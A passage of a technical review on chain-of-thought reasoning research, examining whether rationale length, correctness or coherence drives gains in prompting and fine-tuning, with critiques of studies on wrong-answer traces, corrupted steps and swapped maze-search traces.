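The best-known argument for length comes from *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, in which Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) lengthened the rationales in GPT-3.5's prompt examples. They added up to five kinds of step: explaining words in the question, rereading it, summarizing progress, checking the answer and writing an equation. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 78.8% with model-written rationales and from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten ones. Accuracy also rose on most of the other seven test sets, though a few scores fell. When the researchers merged sentences to shorten the rationales, accuracy dropped to about the level without examples.

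They then put one error into each example, found that this did little harm in arithmetic, and concluded that the length of a rationale matters more than its accuracy. But the errors were very mild. In one example, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The altered rationale includes "10 + 8 = 48", but its next sentence still has 10 + 38 = 48, so the example contains the full correct calculation and the right answer. In problems about flipping coins, where later steps build on earlier ones, a single error often ruined the reasoning.

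The longer rationales also included useful work that the model can imitate, such as writing an equation or checking an answer, so they differed in more than length. Jin and colleagues also reported the result for each test set at the number of steps that worked best on it, which exaggerates the gain.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, add that longer examples change what the model writes as well as how much it writes. Nobody had checked whether the longer rationales had the same content as the shorter ones. Wang and Reid's experiments try to hold the content constant.

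### Short and long versions of the same plan

Comparing a model's short and long answers is misleading, because models write more when a question is hard for them. For Qwen3 4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. Wang and Reid therefore had each of 25 models answer the same question many times, and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model that could not see the numbers judged whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejudged 6,065 pairs as a check.

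The table gives the accuracy of the longer responses minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Difference in percentage points | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
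| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For the independently trained reasoning models, the pooled difference was half a percentage point in favor of shorter responses. The distilled DeepSeek models were the exception, and the 8-billion-parameter version also gained 4.6 points from longer responses on GSM8K. Other developers' models with the same starting point, teacher and training recipe showed no such gain, so it seems to be specific to DeepSeek's models. Two models without reasoning training also did better with longer responses on GSM8K, Mistral 7B by 7.9 points and Qwen3 0.6B by 4.6.

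Two language models then labeled what the longer responses added, without being told which response was right. The longer responses restated or elaborated on earlier steps no more often when they were right than when they were wrong. They checked results more often when they were right among the DeepSeek models, and to some extent among the independent reasoning models. This suggests that extra text helps when it checks a result rather than restating or elaborating on earlier steps, but the correlation doesn't prove that the checks made the responses right.

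Both responses in a pair contain a complete rationale, so the test shows only that more words add nothing once the reasoning is there. It can't show how much the tokens of the shorter rationale helped just by giving the model more computation. It also leaves out cases in which a longer response helped because the model found a better plan.

### Rewritten, masked and padded rationales

In a second set of experiments, Wang and Reid took rationales from four models and had a language model write short and long versions with the same calculations. Each model then read one version, with the numbers masked, and had to answer immediately. Across eight test sets, seven of which Jin and colleagues had also used, the models typically scored 1 to 4 points higher with the long versions than with the short ones.

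Results varied widely around this average. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, OLMo 2 7B gained 27.6 points from the long version. On coin flips, Qwen3 30B lost 20.6 points while Qwen3 32B gained 16.4. The effect also depended on which model wrote the text. On GSM8K, OLMo gained 0.6 points from its own long versions and 4.1 from those written by Qwen3 32B, which were also somewhat longer.

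When the researchers replaced every number with a uniform placeholder, the advantage of the long versions grew to a median of 3.24 times its earlier size. They see this as evidence that the wording carries useful information. In their example, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. After masking, the short version, "6 + 8 = 14", keeps little more than its plus sign, while the long one still describes him acquiring some toys and giving some away. Masking therefore removes more of the short version's content, which inflates the long version's advantage. The paper also describes the main test as already masking all the numbers, so it is unclear why the effect grew so much.

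The most direct test of length used filler. Qwen3 32B turned reference solutions to GSM8K problems into rationales of different lengths. The models read these rationales, with the numbers visible, before answering. The shortest rationales averaged 19 words, and a longer version averaged 139. For the filler condition, the researchers padded the shortest rationales to about 119 words with fluent, irrelevant text.

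| Difference in percentage points | Padded minus short | Longer rationale minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The padding recovered none of the longer rationale's advantage for most models. Only Mistral 7B clearly gained from it, but padding accounted for only 4.9 of the 29.6 points between the short and longer versions, or 17%.

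Even the 19-word rationales raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, so a few words with the right content produced most of the gain. Shortening models' own 300-word rationales to about 27 words caused no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. But replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, models did 9 to 34 points worse with a corrupted rationale than with none.

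### How much extra tokens could explain

The best estimate for a strong model comes from Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt also tested with reasoning on the same competition problems. It solved 45.2% when answering at once, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore added 5.8 percentage points, 13% of the 45.4 that reasoning added. A shortage of filler doesn't explain the gap, since the model solved 51.5% with filler that counted to 1,000 and 50.2% with filler that counted to 3,000.

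The share could be higher if models use extra positions better when those positions hold natural text, and lower if part of the filler gain is unrelated to the question, as in the blocked-attention test. It also varies by task. Filler kept 91% of the gain on the paired-list problem, which Pfau's team designed for parallel work and trained a model to solve. Models without such training show the clearest gains from filler on arithmetic, short sequences of equations and combinations of recalled facts, and these gains appear mostly in large models released since 2024.

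None of this can explain the older results on flawed prompt examples. Text-davinci-002 and the other models in those experiments date from before 2024, and filler didn't help the models from that period that researchers tried. Length also can't explain why invalid rationales kept 73% of the gain on GSM8K while irrelevant ones of similar length did worse than no steps.

Extra depth is a more plausible source of the benefit, but it depends on what the model writes. A written token allows a longer calculation only if it carries a result that later steps need. A rationale with bad logic or false statements can still provide this depth if it contains those results.

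## Fine-tuning on reasoning that reaches wrong answers

Training data can also contain flawed steps. Several teams have trained models only on reasoning traces that end in wrong answers, and found that these traces were nearly as useful for training as ones that end in right answers.

A developer who wants to teach a model to reason usually starts with a teacher, often a stronger model. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The developer then fine-tunes the weaker model, the student, on the solutions that pass. Fine-tuning lowers the loss

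$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where *x* is the question and *y_t* is the trace's *t*-th token. The student thus learns to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote, given the question and the tokens before it.

Developers discard traces with wrong answers because the student would learn to imitate their mistakes. But the loss weights every token equally, and a wrong sum may be only a few tokens in a trace of more than a thousand. The steps after it can still be good, as in the inaccurate rationale about Leah's chocolates, where only the first sum is wrong.

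### Altered content and altered order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, first showed that fine-tuning on reasoning traces needs little data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Then, to find out what the model learns from traces, they altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in several ways and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They trained another copy on about the same number of QwQ traces with wrong answers.

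The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The retained gain here uses the untrained student as its baseline, because the team did not train a student on answers alone.

| Training traces | Accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 0% |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
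| All digits random | 2.7% | −424% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% | 72% |

The paper lists the untrained student's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%. With the paper's figure, wrong-answer traces would keep 67% of the gain instead of 73%. Either way, the 3.2-point drop that the paper emphasizes is a quarter to a third of the gain.

Simple arithmetic may explain the seemingly bizarre results for random digits. When a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are unchanged and another 7% are right by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits appears only about 7% of the time, so the student can still learn the right one. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally common, so the student can't learn which is right.

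Li and colleagues next shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces, without rewording any step.

| Accuracy (retained gain) | A third of steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% (67%) | 57.2% (25%) | 56.1% (16%) |
| Deleted | 62.3% (67%) | 53.5% (−5%) | 49.5% (−38%) |
| Replaced | 63.7% (78%) | 52.0% (−18%) | 44.5% (−79%) |

They concluded that the benefit depends on structure and hardly at all on content. The students closely copied the surface features of disordered traces. After training on shuffled steps, a student began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Both kinds of student still wrote long responses, so length alone did not preserve the benefit.

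In this paper, "structure" largely means that each step follows from the ones before it. In this report's terms, the students tolerated inaccurate steps but not incoherent ones. The result is therefore evidence that logic matters in training data.

The contrast also depends on how many steps are out of place. When only a third were, the damage was about the same as from wrong answers. Differences of one or two points mean little, because two of the four tests have no more than 40 problems. For example, removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences did slightly more harm than removing all of them.

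Training on sound reasoning did not always help. When the team trained the same student on short, conventional solutions from a public data set, its average score fell to 43.8%, about ten points below the untrained student and 19 below the student trained on long traces with wrong answers.

### Wrong traces against correct human solutions

*Shape of Thought* compares wrong traces with correct solutions written by people. The teacher model, Gemma 2 27B, generated 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They trained small student models on one kind of solution at a time. The table also shows how the student models did before this training, with four examples in the prompt.

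| Accuracy | Prompt examples, no training | Human, right | Teacher, right | Teacher, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH-500, Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MBPP (programming), Gemma 2 2B | – | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP (programming), Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40% | 49% | 43% |
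| Countdown, Gemma 2 2B | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |

On GSM8K, students trained on the teacher's wrong traces scored 11 and 20 points higher than those trained on human solutions. This comparison makes the wrong traces look better than they are, because training on the human solutions worked hardly better than putting a few examples in the prompt. The lead on MATH-500 is small, and the figures are the best that each student reached at any point in training. Averaged over all runs, Llama scored 15% on MATH-500 with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions.

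The result was different on Countdown, where the student has to reach a target number using each of several given numbers once, as in 86 − 50 + 63 − 42 = 57. Fine-tuning on wrong traces kept 33% of the gain over prompting with examples for Gemma and 23% for Llama. The students could barely do this task before fine-tuning, and one incorrect operation makes the answer wrong.

The researchers suspected that the students learned so little from human solutions because the style was unfamiliar. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma 2 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the teacher's, which means the human text was harder for it to predict. To test this explanation, the researchers had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter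 student and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger student reached only 34% when trained on the teacher's own right-answer traces.

Style probably matters, but the paraphrases may have changed more than style. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the paper's example, about a random point in a square, the paraphrase of the human solution adds the formula for the area of a circle and a standard line giving the final answer.

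### Right and wrong traces from one teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, removed the difference in style by taking the traces with right answers and those with wrong answers from the same teacher. Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A checking program sorted the attempts into 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The table shows the average accuracy of four student models on five mathematics tests after training with the standard loss.

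| Student | Untrained | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

With results from a second version of the loss included, students trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on right-answer traces and kept 94.7% of the gain. The two sets of traces are not perfectly matched, since wrong answers come more often from hard problems. Harder problems might make better training material, which could hide some of the harm from the errors.

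The results were similar outside mathematics. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, Qwen3 4B averaged 38.9% after training on wrong-answer traces and 37.3% after training on right-answer ones, up from 27.4%. Training on traces for science questions raised its mathematics score to 44.6% with right answers and 43.7% with wrong ones, slightly more than training on mathematics had done. The gap between right-answer and wrong-answer training was also small with traces from a Gemma teacher and with long traces from Qwen3 4B with its reasoning mode on.

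Yu and colleagues propose that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem down and continuing until it is finished, and that they apply it to what they already know. Several further results support this:

- Students did about as well with 128 attempts at each of 500 problems as with 4 attempts at each of 16,000.
- Larger students improved almost as much when the training problems were all ones they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.
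- On the training problems themselves, Qwen3 4B rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after seeing only wrong answers to them, compared with 36.4% after seeing right ones. If it had memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

Another measurement in the paper suggests that the students already knew much of the mathematics. Before training, only 19.1% of Qwen3 4B's individual attempts at the test problems were right, but it solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training, that second figure was 69.6% with right-answer traces and 69.5% with wrong-answer traces. Training mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If correct traces teach little new mathematics, the mistakes in wrong ones can do little harm. This would also explain why training on wrong traces worked so much worse on Countdown, where the students had more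 to learn.

Adding wrong-answer traces can help when right-answer ones are scarce. Fine-tuned on 512 right-answer traces, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests. Adding five times as many wrong-answer traces raised this to 26.4%, though the benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also found that adding wrong-answer traces helped, mainly on subjects that were not in the training data. They attribute this partly to valid steps in those traces and partly to reduced overfitting (learning the details of the training data too closely).

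### How wrong is a wrong trace?

All these experiments sort traces by their final answer, which is a poor guide to the steps. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the teacher had to multiply a chain of fractions,

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4 = 502. In the wrong trace, the teacher correctly rewrote each fraction as (*k* + 1)/*k* but started at *k* = 2 instead of 1. It then canceled the terms correctly and got 503/2. One step is wrong, but the rest demonstrates the method well. The paper acknowledges that many of its wrong traces are "near-correct" in this way, and that its conclusion applies to isolated errors, not to reasoning that fails completely.

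*Shape of Thought* reports a manual review of ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers, Gemma and Qwen. Six of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and seven of Qwen's had only minor problems, while four of Gemma's right-answer traces and two of Qwen's contained wrong reasoning. These samples are tiny. In one pair of Gemma's traces, the wrong-answer trace is the better one to learn from. The problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. In the right-answer trace, Gemma counted the same three combinations three times and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happens to be correct. In the wrong-answer trace, it divided the problem into the proper cases but miscounted two of them and got 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

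*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that checking programs can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A set of traces labeled wrong by such a program may therefore include some with no errors.

So these studies show that student models can learn from mostly sound reasoning traces, but not that illogical steps teach as well as logical ones. To test that, researchers have to alter the steps themselves.

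### False steps before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models on questions whose reasoning steps a program can check. One question asks who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University. According to the passage, he worked there from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The correct trace gives the time relation ("during") and the relevant fact (the museum job). A program made the incorrect trace by picking a wrong relation and a wrong fact, but kept the right answer.

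The researchers also trained student models on only questions and answers, as a true answer-only baseline. CoTemp QA contains questions like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI contains simple puzzles about short stories.

| Accuracy | Answer only | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
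| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp QA, the two small students scored 11 and 6 points higher when trained on incorrect steps than on correct ones. Elsewhere, students trained on incorrect steps usually did worse. Qwen did better with them on bAbI, but only by three questions.

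On CoTemp, correct steps lowered both small students' accuracy below the answer-only baseline, so there was no benefit for incorrect steps to retain. These students could evidently find the answer in the passage without the steps. Correct steps clearly helped in only one row of the table, Qwen on MARCO, where incorrect steps kept 74% of the gain.

The students' own steps are harder to interpret. On CoTemp QA, students trained on incorrect steps named the right time relation only about a fifth of the time. But on MARCO, they picked the right passage more often than students trained on correct steps (for Qwen, 52.5% against 40.6%). This is implausible for students trained only on wrong passages, and suggests a problem with the labels or the scoring.

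Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces on a five-point scale, with 25 people rating each of four kinds. People found the program's correct traces easiest to follow (4.84) and DeepSeek-R1's long traces hardest (3.46), with summaries and explanations of R1's traces in between. In a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the same team reports that R1's traces produced the most accurate student for three of four models, while the program's traces, correct or incorrect, did worst. Traces that people find clear are therefore not necessarily good for training. However, the researchers had kept only the R1 traces with right answers, so this comparison doesn't show that bad logic is useful.

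### When flawed traces do harm

Another experiment in *Shape of Thought* is the clearest test of bad logic on ordinary mathematics. The researchers prompted the teacher model to write completely flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The answer is 3, but the teacher multiplied by the square root of 24, divided by the cube root of 4 and got 9.26. The researchers made several mixtures of flawed solutions and solutions with right answers, and trained Gemma 2 2B on each.

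| Share of completely flawed traces | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

With no training and no prompt examples, the student scored 12%, so training on the fully flawed traces made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces had raised its score to 19%. The fully flawed traces were about as close to the student's own style as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.57. Familiar style may explain why a teacher's traces beat human ones, but it doesn't make up for fully flawed reasoning.

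Errors that carry into later steps do more damage than isolated ones. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a 410-million-parameter model on arithmetic traces written by a program. In one version, the program changed some of the digits after finishing each trace correctly. The model still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits changed in every trace. In the other, the program changed numbers while it was computing, so later steps built on the errors. When it changed more than half of the new numbers, the model failed on every task.

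Comparing the two percentages helps to explain why a single slip does so little harm, although they are not equivalent, because one early change can make everything after it wrong. A trace with one slip still shows the student many valid steps that follow from a wrong number, but few steps follow from earlier ones when half of the numbers change as the program runs. Havrilla and Iyer also put such traces into GPT-4's prompt, where even isolated digit changes steadily reduced its accuracy on addition. Random errors can average out over the thousands of traces used in fine-tuning, but GPT-4's prompt contained only six examples.

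Other studies also find that the effect depends on how many steps are wrong. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), corrupting 5% to 20% of the training steps caused no clear drop in Qwen3-4B's performance. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) uses questions that combine two facts. Models trained with a few wrong steps could still handle new combinations, but they did worse as the share of wrong steps grew, and the paper calls the harm from completely incorrect steps "enormous".

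Traces can even be deliberately rewritten so that training on them barely helps. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) does this to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its output. Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on ordinary traces, 8.6% after training on rewritten ones and 5.2% after training on answers alone. Compared with answers alone, the rewritten traces gave about 6% of the gain that ordinary traces did. The developers tuned the rewriting to make training less effective, so the result can't be attributed to one kind of flaw.

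Training on bad reasoning traces can harm a student model even when the traces end in the right answer. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* by training Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to 935 problems. The model had written one set of solutions without seeing the answers and another set to fit them. Every trace in both sets ended in the right answer.

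| Accuracy | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500, easiest problems | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the first set left its accuracy unchanged and training on the second made it much worse. The second set's shorter traces did not cause the drop, because the model still scored 95.0% when trained on the first set's traces cut to the same length.

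The harm came mainly from traces that stated the answer early and then argued toward it. Training only on traces that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning produced a score of 64.2%, while training on the rest produced 86.2%. When the researchers still showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer before stating it, the score was 90.7%. The early-answer traces resemble the invalid rationale about Leah's chocolates. In a prompt, rationales of that kind kept most of the benefit of sound ones, but training on early-answer traces taught a strong model to state answers early on new problems too.

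A student's answers can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's steps on medical questions before and after training on another model's traces. On 784 questions it answered correctly both times, wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% of those the judges could classify. Most of the experiments with wrong-answer traces scored only the final answers, so they would have missed such a decline.

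## Training on reasoning copied from a different problem

Most of the flawed traces in the fine-tuning experiments were at least about the right problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead paired each training problem with a complete, correct trace for a different problem. Their models learned to solve mazes about as well as models trained on the right traces, and in one setting much better. The same swap later failed on arithmetic.

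The researchers chose mazes because a program can check every step of a search, which is rarely possible with reasoning in ordinary language. They trained their main models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge to draw on.

### Searching a maze

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The model has to write a plan, a series of moves from a start cell to a goal cell. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if a shorter route exists.

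The traces come from A* ("A star"), a standard search algorithm. For each cell *n* that it finds, A* computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number still needed. Here *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest *f* and adds that cell's free neighbors to the list, until it closes the goal.

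Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has its start at (0,0), its goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0).

| Cell closed | *g* + *h* = *f* | Cells created |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 + 2 = 2 | (0,1) with *f* = 4 |
| (0,1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | (1,1) with *f* = 4, (0,2) with *f* = 6 |
| (1,1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | (2,1) with *f* = 4, (1,2) with *f* = 6 |
| (2,1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | (2,0) with *f* = 4, (2,2) with *f* = 6 |
| (2,0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | None, since this is the goal |

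A* goes around the wall in four moves and never explores the three cells with an *f* of 6. Each operation in a training trace lists a cell's coordinates, its *g* and its *h*. The second row of the table would be written as "close 0 1 c1 c3", "create 1 1 c2 c2" and "create 0 2 c2 c4". Traces for the full-sized mazes are often thousands of tokens long.

The checking program replays a trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation. In the small grid, it would reject a trace that created (1,0), which is a wall, or that closed (2,2) before creating it. It also rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, never closes the goal, or gives a plan that differs from the route it found.

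This makes the test strict about illegal steps, since even one far from the route invalidates the whole trace. But the paper's list of errors doesn't include closing a cell when another open cell has a lower *f*, so a trace could apparently pass without following A*'s central rule.

### Correct, swapped and missing traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained three copies of a Qwen2.5 model with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, on 500,000 mazes. The training data for the first copy gave only the plan for each maze. The data for the second also included a correct search trace before the plan. For the third, the trace came from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal, but the plan was still correct for the original maze.

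The researchers made one training set with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. For another, they scattered walls at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project that trained transformers on A* traces. They tested every model on five kinds of maze, with 1,000 mazes of each kind. These included Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which have no loops, and Drunkard's Walk mazes, which are caves carved out by random steps.

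| Right plans (%) | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson set, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson set, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson set, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style set, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style set, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

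On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces gave 105% of the gain over answers alone that correct traces gave. The 3.4-point lead over correct traces is too small to mean much, because retraining the Searchformer-style model from different random starting values changed its accuracy with correct traces by up to 9 points.

The lead of swapped traces is much more reliable on the Searchformer-style set. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, they led by 33 points in the main run and by 21 points (87.8% against 66.3%) in the repetition. With a new random assignment of traces to mazes, the score was 92.5%. The paper reports no answer-only model for this set, so the retained gain is unknown.

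The swapped models wrote no valid traces. They typically began searching from the wrong cell or walked into a wall, then gave a plan for the maze they had actually received.

### Right plans after invalid traces

Training on correct traces didn't guarantee that a model would write valid ones either. On mazes like those in the training set, an invalid trace preceded 2.3% of the Wilson model's correct plans and 18.9% of the Searchformer-style model's. The published Searchformer models also often wrote invalid traces before correct plans.

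To study harder mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes for which A*'s trace was 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of A*'s trace in tokens | Right plans | Share of right plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The researchers conclude that the link between a valid trace and a right plan is a by-product of the training data. But accuracy fell along with validity, which we would also expect if the model relied on its trace and could no longer write it properly.

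The length of the traces shows how narrow the model's imitation of A* was. The rank correlation between the Wilson model's trace lengths and those of A* was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. The model also solved five of 100 trivial grids with no maze between start and goal, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Reinforcement learning on top

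The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models further on 10,000 new mazes, using the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The table shows results on mazes of the same kind as those in each model's training set.

| Before → after | Right plans | Share of right plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
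| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but validity rose slightly in one model trained on correct traces and fell by almost half in the other. Multiplying the two columns shows that the second model's entire net gain came from mazes it solved after an invalid trace. These rose from 11% to 50% of all mazes, while mazes it solved after a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%.

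### A pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English sentences.

| Right plans (%) | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
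| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They write that their findings can carry over to pretrained models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's. But fine-tuning on answers alone raised it just as much. On Wilson and Kruskal mazes, answer-only training left almost no room for any trace to improve accuracy. On depth-first mazes, correct traces raised the answer-only score by 21 points, while swapped traces lowered it by 1.6, so swapped traces retained −8% of the gain from correct ones. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, both kinds of trace lowered the score, and swapped traces lowered it more.

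The main result therefore did not replicate in the pretrained model. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format.

### What a swapped trace might provide

The same research group sets out its interpretation in a position paper. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that a trace can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. What may matter is that the traces follow a consistent pattern which the model can fit. They suggest treating a trace as an addition *A* to the problem *T* that makes success more likely:

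$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T).$$

The formula doesn't require *A* to be readable, but it restates the fact that traces help without explaining why one addition works better than another. The paper calls the idea speculative. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter.

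Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces need not have a readable meaning. They conclude that users should check a model's answers directly instead of judging them by how sensible the trace looks. They also cite Dualformer as support, which improved accuracy by training on A* traces with steps removed. That is weaker evidence than the swap, because the remaining steps still belonged to the right maze.

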